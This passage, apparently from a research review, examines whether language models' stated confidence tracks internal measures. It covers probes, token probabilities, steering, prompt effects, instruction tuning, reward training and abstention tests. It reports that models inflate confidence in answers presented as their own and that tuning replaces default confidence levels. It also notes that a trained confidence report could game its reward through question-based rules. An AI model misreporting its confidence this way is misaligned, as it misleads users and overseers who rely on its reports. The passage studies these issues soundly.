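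For the steering experiments, Miao and Ungar added 11 different notes to the rating prompt to produce a wide range of stated confidence. For each question, they subtracted the average activations for low ratings from those for high ratings. They averaged these differences across questions to get a direction, then added it to the model's activations at different strengths. The table shows average stated confidence on mathematics problems.

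| Model | Strength −0.75 | No steering | Strength +0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 23.1% | 64.7% | 99.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 18.2% | 45.3% | 85.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 29.3% | 66.0% | 92.5% |

A direction computed only from mathematics problems also changed stated confidence on other subjects, though much less in Qwen2.5-7B than in the other two models. Directions from the base models worked in the instruction-tuned versions.

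This is good evidence that the direction affects the stated number, but the direction may represent the report policy. One of the notes included the instruction "Assign confidence below 20 for most problems". Subtracting activations within a question removes differences in difficulty but leaves differences between the notes. Steering may therefore have the same effect as telling the model to give higher or lower numbers.

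Finally, Miao and Ungar used the accuracy probe to set a target for each question and steered the model's stated confidence towards it. Calibration error fell from 35.1 to 3.3 percentage points in Mistral, from 14.9 to 3.7 in Llama and from 36.0 to 10.7 in Qwen. The improvement confirms that the probe is informative, and the method could be useful in practice. But it doesn't show that the model could have used the same information itself, because the researchers' probe supplied the estimate. A script that printed the probe's prediction would probably have been well calibrated too.

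### Does the model know and fail to say?

A cosine near zero is weak evidence that a model specifically separates accuracy from stated confidence, because random directions in a high-dimensional space are also nearly perpendicular. The cosine of two random directions in n dimensions has a standard deviation of about 1/√n. The residual stream of Qwen2.5-7B has 3,584 dimensions, so about 95% of random pairs have a cosine between −0.033 and 0.033. In a later check, Miao and Ungar compared ten directions for accuracy with ten for stated confidence. The average angle between the two sets was 76.0° to 79.6°, compared with 79.1° for random sets.

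Perpendicular probes can even measure the same thing. Suppose a model stores one quantity in two places, and each probe reads a different copy. Their weights are (1, 0) and (0, 1), so their cosine is zero, but their scores are always identical. Real probes for correctness show a less extreme version of this. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2025) found little similarity between probes trained on different tasks. In *Correctness Is a Direction* (2026), the cosine between such directions never exceeded 0.31 and was mostly between −0.17 and 0.17.

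Miao and Ungar's other checks are stronger. Removing the ten accuracy directions left the probe for stated confidence with 96% to 99% of its explanatory power. The directions for one quantity alone explained at most 5.6% of the variation in the other, so the two probes weren't simply reading copies of the same signal. This supports the claim that the model makes little use of the information in the accuracy probe when it states its confidence, but it doesn't show that the model uses that information for anything else.

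Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, tested whether a model uses the information a probe can find in it. They instructed Gemma-2-9B to answer deceptively when judging statements as true or false, and split its activations into thousands of simpler features. Of the 100 features that mattered most to a truth probe, only 12 were among the 100 to which the model's output was most sensitive. Removing features that ranked highly on both lists changed 13% to 27% of the answers. Removing features important only to the probe changed 6%, and removing random features changed 1%.

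The gap was smaller when the researchers chose the features on half the statements and tested them on the rest, at 12.2% for shared features and 8.5% for those important only to the probe. Even so, a probe's success doesn't establish how much the model relies on what the probe finds. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that a flexible enough probe can reach high accuracy by exploiting noise. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found the opposite problem in image models, where replacing some activations changed the output even though probes could read little from them.

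### Recalling a fact and getting it right

Even if a model uses an internal signal, that signal may not indicate whether its answer is true. A model may wrongly complete "Barack Obama was born in the city of" with "Chicago" because it has learned a strong association between the two names. In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) argue that such mistakes involve much the same internal process as recalling a fact correctly.

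In one study, researchers gave LLaMA-3-8B and Mistral-7B 12,293 factual prompts. For each wrong answer, they blocked the flow of information from the subject's name to the last token and measured how much the output probabilities changed. If the change was larger than the average for correct answers, they classed the mistake as associated with the subject. Otherwise, they classed it as unassociated. LLaMA made 1,406 associated mistakes and 7,381 unassociated ones.

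A probe on the last token separated LLaMA's correct answers from unassociated mistakes with an AUROC of 0.93, but from associated mistakes with an AUROC of only 0.69. For token probability, the AUROC fell from 0.86 to 0.49, which is no better than chance. Methods based on agreement also did poorly on associated mistakes. Token probability, agreement and a probe can therefore all indicate high confidence in the same false answer, so matching results from the three aren't independent evidence that the answer is right.

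Associated mistakes and correct answers are similar partly because of how Cheang and colleagues defined them, but interventions on other parts of the computation also affected both similarly. An AUROC of 0.69 means that the activations still carry some information about truth, so it is fair to say that they mainly reflect recall, but not that they reflect only recall.

Recall could also explain some of the more encouraging evidence about probes. In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) trained probes on trivia questions and found that they predicted accuracy on other sets of factual questions before the model started to answer. The probes outperformed stated confidence, and their scores correlated strongly with whether a model said "I don't know". Because the probes worked on other question sets, they are unlikely to have relied on a quirk of one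 set. But a signal for whether the model has strong associations with a subject would also carry over between factual questions and help predict when the model declines to answer.

### Rules for choosing a measure and describing a mismatch

- For most tests, start with agreement. It needs no internal access, works for models that reason first and had the best resolution in Ghosh and colleagues' comparison.
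- Use answer-token probabilities for short answers without reasoning. Calculate them in the prompt that produced the answer, and publish that prompt in full.
- Use a probe only after comparing it with a classifier that sees just the text and with a probe on another model's activations. To test for information about a particular answer, compare right and wrong attempts at the same question, using activations from after each attempt.
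- Calibrate a measure on separate questions before comparing its level with a stated percentage. An agreement of 0.50 doesn't mean that the answer has a 50% chance of being right.
- Compare measures within each set of questions. Ghosh and colleagues' correlation of 0.086 rose to 0.83 after they calibrated the scores for each model and question set separately, mostly because some sets were harder than others.
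- Report AUROC as well as calibration error, with confidence intervals for the difference between measures.

A claim that a model's stated confidence doesn't match an internal measure should name the measure, as in "the model stated 90% confidence but gave the same answer in only half of its repeated attempts". The table shows how much we can conclude from some common findings.

| Finding | What it supports | What it leaves open |
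|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence is high, but repeated answers vary | The stated number doesn't reflect how much the answers vary | Whether the model could detect that variation in a single attempt |
| A probe predicts accuracy better than the stated number does | The activations contain information missing from the number | Whether the model uses it, and whether it is more than question difficulty |
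| Stated confidence and every internal measure are high, but the answer is wrong | The number is consistent with the internal measures | Whether the number depends on any of them |

None of these findings justifies saying that the model knew its answer was wrong. That claim needs evidence that the information affects the model's behaviour, such as whether it withholds the answer, or an intervention like the steering experiment by Kumaran and colleagues.

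## How the question and the training shape the report

When a model's stated confidence disagrees with an internal measure, the cause may be the question, which can change what the model computes as well as what it writes. The cause may also be the training that shaped how the model reports its confidence.

### What a rating question did to eight models

The most detailed evidence about the effect of asking concerns moods, not confidence. Martorell and Bianchi tested eight instruction-tuned models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. Besides their happy-versus-sad probe for wellbeing, they built probes for interest, focus and impulsivity. They generated 100 ten-turn conversations with each model, using another model to play the user. After every reply, they copied the conversation and, in the copy, asked the model for a rating from 0 to 9, such as how happy it was at that moment. The original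 conversation continued without the question.

They read each probe at three points:

- over the whole reply before the question
- at the first token of the answer to the question
- at the first token of the model's next ordinary reply, in the original conversation

The last two readings differ only in the user message that comes before them, so comparing them isolates the effect of the question.

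The rating question shifted the probe scores by a median of 3.1 standard deviations, and so did a neutral question about the length of the previous reply. Scores at the start of consecutive ordinary replies had a median correlation of 0.50. But the score after a question correlated only weakly with the score at the next ordinary reply, at 0.12 for the rating question and 0.15 for the neutral one.

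The ratings matched the probes better after the question than before it. In the combinations of model and state where the association was positive and significant, the probe explained 2.0% of the variation in ratings before the question and 13.6% after it. Selecting the significant cases inflates both figures, but across all 32 combinations (eight models and four states), the probe still explained more after the question (8.4%) than before it (1.0%). Over the ten turns, average ratings of wellbeing, interest and focus rose while the corresponding probe scores fell.

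The ratings were also not very specific to the state in the question. A rating was most strongly associated with its own probe in only 9 of the 32 combinations, when chance would give about 8 with four probes. In the 8-billion-parameter LLaMA model, the wellbeing rating had a standardized association of 0.77 with the interest probe and 0.10 with the wellbeing probe. However, a comparison with shuffled probes found that ratings were slightly more associated with the matching probe.

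A model's ratings of itself also resembled its ratings of the user, with an association of 0.27 to 0.38 depending on the state. Its ratings of itself were only slightly more closely associated with its ratings of "the assistant", at 0.31 to 0.44, even though "the assistant" also refers to the model.

Even so, the ratings depended partly on the directions the probes measured. Steering from the low end of a probe to the high end moved the rating the expected way in 25 of the 32 combinations. The average change was 0.9 to 2.1 points, depending on the state. In two models, Martorell and Bianchi also steered along 20 random directions, and the probe had a larger effect than any of them in four of eight cases.

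The timing of the steering mattered too. In the 3-billion-parameter LLaMA model, steering only before the question barely changed the rating for three of the four states. Steering from the question onwards produced 68% to 104% of the full effect.

### What the shift means for stated confidence

A shift of 3.1 standard deviations need not be a large change of mood, because part of it may reflect the kind of answer the model was about to give. The model was about to write a single digit at the second reading and ordinary prose at the third. All six questions in this format moved the probes in the same direction on average, whatever they asked about. Martorell and Bianchi also acknowledge that a probe read just before the digit may pick up the rating itself, which would help explain why the probe and the rating matched.

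In either case, the rating is not a good measure of the earlier state. Asking the model how it had felt while writing its last reply helped only slightly, raising the association with the earlier probe reading by at most 0.05.

The result may not apply to stated confidence. The experiment tested affective states in fairly small models compressed to 4-bit form. It used one wording for each state and gave the models no chance to reason before answering. Confidence also concerns a particular answer, and Kumaran and colleagues found evidence that models form it before they are asked to state it.

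*When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether asking a model for its confidence affects its answers. Across eight classification tasks, accuracy was the same with and without the request. In instruction-tuned models, average token-probability confidence was 0.875 with the request and 0.881 without it, and the difference was not significant. In base models, which have not been trained to follow instructions, it was 0.57 or 0.60 with the request, depending on the prompt, and 0.62 without it.

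This suggests that asking tuned models for their confidence has little effect on their answers. But the request was in the same prompt as the task, and the comparison was between output probabilities. A confidence question asked after the answer could still change the activations that a probe reads.

### Praise, criticism and ownership

A sentence unrelated to the task can change a model's stated confidence. Zhang and colleagues had three models rate their confidence from 0 to 10 on tasks preceded by praise, criticism or nonsense, such as "Yesterday I talked to my toaster about philosophy." In another condition, they told the models to make their confidence reflect the probabilities computed from their final layer.

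| Addition to the prompt | Average stated confidence | Correlation with token probability |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.43 | 0.27 |
| Criticism | 8.61 | 0.15 |
| Praise | 8.81 | 0.13 |
| Irrelevant sentence | 8.65 | 0.18 |
| Instruction to reflect probabilities | 8.40 | 0.22 |

Irrelevant sentences raised confidence by about as much as criticism did, so the content of the criticism probably had little to do with the increase. Without that comparison, a researcher might conclude that models become defensive when criticized. Praise raised confidence by a further 0.15 points, which is the most that these averages allow us to attribute to the praise itself. The instruction to reflect probabilities did not significantly change either measure.

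Stated confidence also depends on who appears to have given the answer. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, gave six models multiple-choice questions and asked how confident they were in each of the four options. The same option appeared either in the model's own turn or in the user's turn. On average, the models stated 18.1 percentage points more confidence when the option appeared to be their own. The difference was 35.4 points for Qwen3-30B but only 1.5 for Llama-3.1-70B.

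The option was identical in both cases, so its quality can't explain the difference. P(True) also rose by 15.8 points, but a report policy can affect that score too, so the rise doesn't show that the models' internal assessment of the option changed.

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues recommend attributing the answer to the user when asking a model for its confidence, because this reduced calibration error. However, three of the four options in each question were wrong and the models were overconfident, so lower confidence scores would have reduced the error even without better separating right options from wrong ones.

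### Round numbers and unfamiliar scales

The scale can hide differences in confidence. Dai and Wang found that each of the six models they tested used only 15 to 28 different numbers on the usual 0–100 scale. Each model's three most common numbers made up 78% to 92% of its responses. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave 100 on 68.4% of questions and was right on 79% of those. GPT-5.2 most often gave 95, and 85% of those answers were right.

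Changing the ends of the scale shows whether a model adapts its number. If a model has confidence p between 0 and 1, its number on a scale from l to u should be:

c = l + (u − l)p

A confidence of 0.90 should become 90 on a 0–100 scale, 96 on a 60–100 scale and about 66 on a 0–73 scale. If a model writes 95 on both of the first two scales, its stated confidence is 0.95 on the first and 0.875 on the second.

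Dai and Wang found that models still gave answers near the top of the scale when it ran from 60 to 100. This alone is weak evidence of a fixed habit, because a model with 0.95 confidence should answer 98 on that scale. A model might also read 60 as "60% sure", although the prompt defined the lowest number as no confidence. The models' preference for round numbers on scales such as 0–73 is stronger evidence, since round numbers have no special meaning there.

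A model's confidence ratings can be informative even when it uses only a few points on the scale. In Servajean and Servajean's experiments, Mistral-Medium-2508 used essentially two points of the five-point scale on some tasks, yet its ratings still helped separate right answers from wrong ones.

Numbers in the prompt can also affect the confidence a model reports. Zhang and colleagues included example answers with confidence scores. When the example scores were identical, the models' own scores varied less, and a very high example score pushed them towards 8 to 10.

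Researchers with access to the output probabilities can recover some of the detail that a single number loses. Martorell and Bianchi averaged the digits 0 to 9, weighting each by its probability. For wellbeing, this average had a rank correlation of 0.44 with the probe after the question, compared with 0.35 for the most probable digit and 0.31 for a randomly sampled one.

### Controls for the question

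Researchers can adapt cover stories and surveys for models. They can also add controls that are impossible with people, because a model can answer different questions from identical copies of a conversation.

- Read the internal measure before asking for confidence, and again at the same point in a copy that continues without the question. A report that matches only the reading taken after the question is poor evidence about the earlier state.
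- Ask a neutral question in the same format, such as how long the last answer was. If it moves the internal measure just as much, the shift isn't specific to confidence.
- Ask the same question about another agent. If a model's ratings of its own mood and the user's rise and fall together, they may both reflect the tone of the conversation. Confidence needs a different interpretation, because an answer is equally likely to be right whoever gives it. A gap between "your answer" and "the user's answer" therefore suggests a bias, while matching numbers are what a good judge would give.
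- Vary the scale and any example numbers, then convert every response to a common range. The converted values should stay roughly the same.
- Give different reasons for the request, for example that a person will check the low-confidence answers or that the numbers will help to format a table. Include an irrelevant sentence of similar length as a baseline. If the answers stay the same but the confidence follows the stated reason, a change in report policy is the likeliest explanation.
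- In a separate copy, ask what the test is probably about. This can identify prompts that reveal the hypothesis, but a model's failure to name it doesn't prove that the prompt had no influence.

### What instruction tuning changes

Researchers can look for the effects of training by comparing a base model with its instruction-tuned version. Zhang and colleagues did this with 30 models from the LLaMA, Mistral and Qwen families. Across individual questions, the average correlation between stated confidence and token-probability confidence was only 0.135. The correlation was slightly higher in tuned models (0.172) than in base models (0.118), but the difference was not quite significant. The calibration error of stated confidence was clearly worse in tuned models (0.287) than in base models (0.191).

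The base and tuned models differed in their prompts as well as their training. The base-model prompts contained two worked examples with confidence scores between 4 and 6, while the tuned-model prompts contained instructions with a single example score of 2. Tuned models also had much higher token-probability confidence, so their internal evidence had changed along with their reports.

Proskurina, Kumar and Komolafe (2026), in *Are You Sure You're Sure?*, compared three matched pairs of models more closely. They took each model's most probable answer, then asked the model how likely that answer was to be right. They also measured answer entropy, which is 0 when one option has all the probability and 1 when all options are equally probable. Each table cell gives the base model's value, then the tuned model's.

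| Model and question set | Accuracy | Answer entropy | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, school science | 82.2% → 82.2% | 0.188 → 0.173 | 49.2% → 90.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, exam questions | 71.8% → 71.7% | 0.430 → 0.131 | 59.8% → 68.7% |
| Mistral-7B, common sense | 57.4% → 69.2% | 0.736 → 0.268 | 47.9% → 92.2% |

The Llama result is the best evidence here of a change in report policy. Stated confidence rose by 41 points while accuracy stayed the same and entropy barely fell. In Qwen, the internal measure changed a lot, but stated confidence rose by only 9 points. In Mistral, everything changed, so the comparison can't show how much of the rise came from the policy.

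Llama's results on the other question sets support the same interpretation. The base model's average confidence was between 47% and 49% on all three sets. The tuned model's was between 90% and 92%, although its accuracy ranged from 68.4% to 82.2% and its entropy was more than twice as high on the exam questions as on school science. Tuning seems mainly to have replaced one default confidence level with another. However, these are averages, and confidence could still vary between questions within a set.

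A higher default confidence can make calibration better or worse. On school science, the calibration error of Llama's stated confidence fell from 33.0 to 8.5 percentage points, because the base model's stated confidence had been far too low. On the exam questions, the error rose from 16.6 to 23.7 points.

The chat format that tuned models use also has a small effect on calibration. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues ran their six tuned models with and without it and compared both with the base versions. Tuning raised the calibration error of token probabilities by an average of 13.1 percentage points, and the chat format added another 2.7.

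Reward training, in which a model learns to produce responses that score highly, may add to overconfidence. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues cite 2025 work by Leng and colleagues, who found that reward models often give higher scores to confident responses, even when those responses are wrong.

The effect of reward training on a particular model is hard to predict. Li, He and colleagues (2026) included ordinary reward training as a baseline in *From Sampling to Cognition*. In Llama-3-8B, it raised the calibration error of stated confidence from 26.5 to 30.9 percentage points and lowered AUROC from 0.594 to 0.506, which is almost chance. In Mistral-7B, calibration error fell from 27.3 to 18.2 points, while AUROC hardly changed.

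Steering directions from base models still work after tuning, so Miao and Ungar suggest that tuned models may keep their confidence signal but fail to report it faithfully. But if those directions represent the base model's policy for reporting confidence, the result shows only that part of that policy survives tuning.

### Training the report to match a target

Developers can also train a model to state a better number. Li and colleagues built a method called CogAlign, which samples ten answers to each training question, checks them against the answer key and groups the wrong ones by meaning. It uses the results to calculate a target for the model's stated confidence:

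- If at least one answer is right, the target is A + 0.25(1 − A)E.
- If none is right, the target is 0.25(1 − U)(1 − E).

A is the share of right answers and U is the share of "don't know" responses. E is the entropy of the wrong answers divided by ln 10, so E is higher when those answers are more varied. In the first formula, E also counts "don't know" responses as a group of wrong answers.

| Ten sampled answers | Target |
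|---|---|
| Six right, four with the same mistake | 0.60 |
| Six right, four with different mistakes | 0.66 |
| Ten with the same mistake | 0.25 |
| Ten with different mistakes | 0.00 |

The model then answers the question and states a confidence c from 0 to 10. Its reward is 1 − 2|c/10 − target|, plus 0.25 if the answer is right. With a target of 0.60, stating 6 earns 1 point and stating 9 earns 0.4, before any bonus.

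On new questions from the two sets used for training, calibration error fell from 26.5 to 7.5 percentage points in Llama-3-8B and from 27.3 to 7.8 in Mistral-7B. AUROC rose from 0.594 to 0.642 in Llama and from 0.610 to 0.727 in Mistral, while accuracy hardly changed. Calibration and discrimination also improved on average across six question sets, four of which were not used in training.

These improvements help anyone who relies on the numbers, but they are weak evidence that the model reads its own internal state. Li and colleagues describe the training target as a measure of internal confidence, yet it depends on the answer key. If a model gives the same wrong answer ten times, its answers agree perfectly, but CogAlign trains it to state 25% confidence.

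The target is also the same for every attempt at a question. If the target is 0.60, the model gets the most reward by stating 6, whether its current answer is right or wrong. The bonus rewards the answer and doesn't depend on the stated number. The model could therefore do well with a rule based only on the question, such as giving low numbers when the names are obscure. That rule could also work on new question sets, so doing well on them doesn't exclude the possibility that the model is using such a rule.

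This training should produce close agreement whether the model uses its internal state or predicts the target from the question, so observing it gives little reason to prefer one explanation over the other.

Evidence from a related kind of training makes it plausible that a model can learn to state its confidence by predicting correctness, with little use of private information about itself. *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) reports training Qwen2.5-72B and Llama3-70B to predict whether their own answers and each other's were right. When the models were given the answers, Qwen predicted Llama's correctness better than Llama did. In another comparison, the two models predicted each model's correctness about equally well. A model with useful private information about itself should have predicted its own correctness better than the other model did. The experiment shows that these models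 gained little from any such information, but not that the information is absent.

### Checks on a trained report

One check is to train a second model on the first model's questions and targets. If the second model predicts the targets for new questions just as well, the first model's success doesn't require access to its own state. The two models should have similar abilities, because a stronger one may be better at judging difficulty.

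Comparing right and wrong attempts at the same question is a useful test for trained reports as well as for probes. A rule based only on the question would give both attempts the same number. Higher confidence in the right attempts would show that the model uses more than the question, but it could be using the text of the answer. To check, researchers can show the same attempts to a second model and see whether it separates right from wrong equally well.

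A third check is to change what the model knows without training it further on confidence. Suppose a model has learned to state 20% on questions about a little-known composer. The researchers then train it on facts about the composer until it answers those questions correctly. If it still states 20%, its stated confidence probably depends on the type of question. If its confidence rises on those questions but not on others, it depends on something that changed with the model's knowledge. The new facts may also have made the composer's name look familiar, so the researchers should include questions about the composer that the training didn't cover and check that confidence stays low on those.

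## Testing stated confidence against what the model does

Another way to check stated confidence is to give the model a decision that should depend on how sure it is. If stated confidences of 60% and 95% come from different internal states, the model should be more likely to withhold or revise the 60% answer, or to pass that question to someone else. Vision scientists use blind walking and throwing for a similar purpose, because an action needn't share the biases of a rating. The comparison is weaker for a language model because its actions are also text, so they may share those biases.

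### Withholding answers when mistakes are expensive

Suppose a model gains 1 point for a right answer, loses λ points for a wrong one and gets nothing for not answering. If its confidence is c, its expected score for answering is c − λ(1 − c), which is positive only when c exceeds λ / (1 + λ). With a penalty of 1 point, it should answer whenever its confidence is above 50%. With a penalty of 10 the threshold is 91%, and with a penalty of 100 it is 99%.

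Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, told ten models about penalties for wrong answers, ranging from 0.1 to 100 points. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level academic questions, the models answered almost everything however large the penalty was. Their stated confidence didn't change with the penalty either, as it shouldn't, because a larger penalty doesn't make an answer more likely to be right. Telling the models to use their confidence when deciding whether to answer made almost no difference.

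On these questions, GPT-5-nano stated an average confidence of 51%. With penalties of 10 or more, its decisions matched the rule above only 19% of the time. When Wang and colleagues used a script to apply the rule to its stated confidence, its average score (adjusted for penalty size) rose from −0.688 to −0.004. The script improved all ten models' scores, and Wang and colleagues conclude that the models had useful confidence estimates but didn't act on them.

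The improvement is weak evidence that the estimates were useful. A model that withheld every answer would have scored 0, and none of the ten reached 0 even with the script. Much of the gain could therefore have come from answering less often, regardless of which answers the script removed.

The failure also doesn't show that stated confidence is disconnected from the model's internal state. A model could have a good estimate of how likely it is to be right and still answer because of a strong trained habit. Servajean and Servajean found that GPT-5 and two other models avoided a risky label when warned about it, so the difficulty may be in withholding an answer rather than in responding to risk. It would be more informative to compare questions and check whether the answers a model withholds are the ones to which it gave low confidence.

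### The two-phase test

Kumaran made this comparison with a design based on experiments with rodents. In those experiments, a rodent smells a mixture of two odours and goes left or right depending on which is stronger. It then either waits for a reward that arrives after a variable delay or leaves to start a new trial. Its willingness to wait is the measure of its confidence. With a model, a researcher can also collect a confidence rating and compare it with the decision.

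The test used separate prompts for each step:

- The model answers a question, without being told that it will later have to decide anything.
- It sees the question and its answer, and rates how likely the answer is to be right on the ten-class scale from "No chance" to "Almost certain". Models that didn't reason first also gave a number from 0 to 100.
- It sees the question and its answer again, but not its rating, and chooses between showing the answer to a user and abstaining.

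Kumaran ran the test on seven models, including Qwen 3 235B both with and without reasoning. Gemma 3 27B, Gemma 4 31B and GPT-4o answered without reasoning, while Gemini 3 Flash, Kimi K2 Think and GPT-oss-120B reasoned first. All of them answered factual questions from SimpleQA, converted to multiple choice, and science and mathematics questions from MMLU-Pro. The four configurations with reasoning also took two harder tests, including Humanity's Last Exam.

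For each measure of confidence, Kumaran calculated a decision–truth gap:

gap = AUROC for abstention − AUROC for correctness

Here the AUROC for abstention is the probability that an answer the model keeps had higher confidence than one it withholds. The table shows the result for Gemma 4 on SimpleQA.

| Measure | AUROC for abstention | AUROC for correctness | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.796 | 0.533 | +0.263 |
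| Token probability | 0.635 | 0.663 | −0.028 |

Gemma 4's stated confidence was a good predictor of which answers the model would keep, but barely better than chance at predicting which were right. Token probability predicted both outcomes about equally well.

Across 46 combinations of model, question set, prompt and rating scale, the average gap was +0.16 for stated confidence and indistinguishable from zero for token probabilities. The wording of the decision prompt strongly affected how often models abstained. GPT-4o withheld 72% of its SimpleQA answers when the prompt included advice to be cautious and 35% when it didn't. But the gap for stated confidence appeared with both prompts.

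### Removing the evidence from the rating

Kumaran argues that stated confidence mainly expresses how ready the model is to stand by its answer. Kumaran acknowledges that the gap alone doesn't establish this, because a gap also appears when a model makes a yes-or-no decision by applying a threshold to a graded estimate of correctness.

Model A from the first ten-answer example shows why. It states 90% confidence for five answers and 60% for the other five, and its AUROC for correctness is 0.71. If it withholds every answer below 80%, its stated confidence predicts abstention perfectly, with an AUROC of 1.00. The two AUROCs differ by 0.29, even if the stated confidence reflects only evidence about correctness.

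Kumaran therefore tested what remained of stated confidence after removing the part that token probability could predict. For each model and question set, this meant fitting a straight line:

stated confidence = α + β × token-probability confidence + residual

If the line predicts 70% for an answer and the model states 85%, the residual is +15 points. Among the models that didn't reason first, the residual of the ten-class rating still predicted abstention, with a median AUROC of 0.64, but it predicted correctness no better than chance (0.49). In the reverse test, token probability with stated confidence removed still predicted both correctness (0.69) and abstention (0.63).

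For Gemma 4 on SimpleQA, the residual's AUROC was 0.768 for abstention and 0.410 for correctness. The subtraction alone can produce a correctness value below 0.5, even if the model was not surer of its wrong answers. Gemma 4's stated confidence was barely related to correctness, so subtracting a measure that is related to correctness leaves a residual that tends to be higher for wrong answers.

Even if stated confidence were only a noisy estimate of correctness, the residual could still predict the model's decisions if they depend on the same noisy estimate. Kumaran reasons that the residual would be pure noise and would predict neither the model's decisions nor correctness. But suppose two answers have the same token probability and are equally likely to be right, and noise makes the model's estimate 80% for one and 60% for the other. If the model withholds anything below 70%, the residuals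 of +10 and −10 predict its decisions perfectly and carry no information about correctness.

The design does rule out noise that affects only the writing of the number, because the model never saw its rating when it made the decision. Whatever the rating and the decision share must arise again when the model rereads the question and answer. It could be a readiness to commit, as Kumaran proposes, or a repeatable mistake in estimating correctness, such as treating a familiar name as a sign that the answer is right. Either would explain why the rating predicts the model's behaviour better than it predicts whether the answer is correct.

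### Token probabilities as a stand-in for evidence

The residual test also assumes that token probability captures most of the model's evidence about its answer. This is a fair approximation for models that don't reason before answering. Token probability had an AUROC for correctness of 0.62 to 0.80, generally higher than that of the ratings. If the ten-class ratings had contained much additional evidence, their residuals should have predicted correctness, and they mostly didn't.

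The 0–100 ratings gave a less clear result. On MMLU-Pro, the residuals left after subtracting token probability had an AUROC for correctness of 0.617 in Gemma 3 and 0.586 in Qwen 3, so the ratings may have contained some evidence that token probability missed. Cheang and colleagues found that token probability can't separate correct answers from mistakes based on a strong association, so subtracting it removes the model's preference for an answer whether or not that preference is justified.

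For reasoning models, token probability is a poor measure of internal confidence, because the reasoning has usually settled the answer by the time the model writes it. Kumaran tried to avoid this by cutting the reasoning off at 95% of its length and asking the model for its current answer. On one of the harder question sets, the probabilities at that point barely predicted correctness, with an AUROC of about 0.52 in Gemini 3 Flash. For that set, Kumaran instead used the probabilities at the end of the reasoning, which raised the AUROC to 0.58.

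Stated confidence predicted correctness better than token probability in four of the seven combinations where Kumaran could compare them. Token probability is such a weak measure of evidence that subtracting it removes little, so it is unsurprising that stated confidence kept a median of about 87% of its power to predict abstention. The gap was positive in 15 of 16 combinations of reasoning model and question set, but only a better measure of evidence could show what causes it. Agreement among repeated attempts would be a good candidate, though it requires more computation.

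### What the activations showed about the decision

Kumaran also tested whether Gemma 4's activations predicted its decision whether to abstain. The model read a question and its own answer, and Kumaran recorded its activations just after the answer, before any mention of abstaining. A probe on these activations predicted the later decision with an AUROC of about 0.94, while a probe for correctness reached 0.66. Combining both kinds of rating with token probability predicted the decision with an AUROC about 0.12 lower than the decision probe's. In Gemma 3, the decision probe reached 0.95 and the correctness probe 0.64.

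We should expect some of this difference, because the model computes its decision from the same question and answer, whereas correctness depends on facts the model may not have. The timing is more informative, because the model's activations had largely separated the answers it would keep from those it would withhold before the prompt offered that choice. The decision probe's scores fell into two clusters, and the smaller one held 15.7% of the answers, close to the 15.3% that Gemma 4 later withheld. At the end of the question, before the answer, the probe reached only 0.68, so most of the signal depended on the answer.

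To test whether such a signal affects the decision, Kumaran computed a steering direction from the 100 answers with the highest stated confidence and the 100 with the lowest, then removed the part it shared with a similar direction for token probability. Steering Gemma 4 towards low confidence as it decided made it abstain more often. Steering towards high confidence had a smaller effect, perhaps because the model rarely abstained anyway. The part specific to token probability also affected abstention.

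This is good evidence that stated confidence is linked to something that can influence behaviour, not just to a habit of writing particular numbers. The direction could still represent general caution rather than an estimate for a specific answer, since either would make the model more likely to abstain.

### When the action is also text

A person walking to a target relies on a calibration of their steps that has little to do with how they talk about distance, but a model's decisions aren't separate from its stated confidence in this way. In Kumaran's test, "Highly likely" and the letter for "abstain" are both continuations of a prompt, and the rating and decision prompts begin with the same sentence. Training could have taught the model one rule for both, such as expressing doubt and abstaining whenever a question contains obscure names. The rating would then predict the decision even if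 neither depended on the evidence for that particular answer.

*Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) argues more broadly that cues in the input can explain results that look like introspection. It notes that people can be misled in a similar way, because their sense of how well they remember something may come from its familiarity rather than the memory itself.

No task removes this problem completely, but some designs make a shared report policy less likely to explain the result:

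- Make the best action depend on something besides confidence, such as how good a possible helper is. A fixed habit of declining difficult-looking questions will not track both.
- Use a task with no cautious option, so that a tendency to sound modest doesn't help.
- Reverse the meaning of the response. Ask which answer a person should check as well as which answer is more likely to be right, and swap the letters for the options.
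- Account for how hard the question looks, using its topic, its length and another model's estimate of its difficulty.

### Asking for help

*Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (Ackerman, 2025) introduces the Delegate Game, which follows several of these principles. A model either answers a question or passes it to a teammate, and tries to maximize the team's score. The prompt first shows the model 50 earlier questions and whether the teammate got each one right. The model should delegate more when the teammate is good and when its own confidence is low.

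Ackerman measured how well a model's uncertainty about a question predicted its decision to delegate, using token probabilities from an earlier test to measure uncertainty. The analysis controlled for the question's topic, its length and the model's guess at how many college-educated people would know the answer. Most models with available token probabilities showed a significant relationship, and the highest partial correlation was nearly 0.5. When Ackerman replaced token probabilities with whether the model's earlier answer was correct, the highest correlation was 0.3.

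Ackerman also asked the models directly how confident they were. Compared with their delegation decisions, their ratings were generally more closely related to surface signs of difficulty and usually less closely related to token probabilities. We would expect this if the models draw more on internal evidence in the game, and more on a learned idea of how confident they ought to sound when asked directly. In a simpler game, where the model could pass on a question but had no teammate, its choices depended more on how hard the question looked.

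One possible flaw is that a model deciding whether to delegate is also preparing an answer, and uncertainty between the possible answers could make "delegate" the most likely token by default. Ackerman checked this by having the model first choose only whether to answer or delegate. The relationship became weaker but generally remained.

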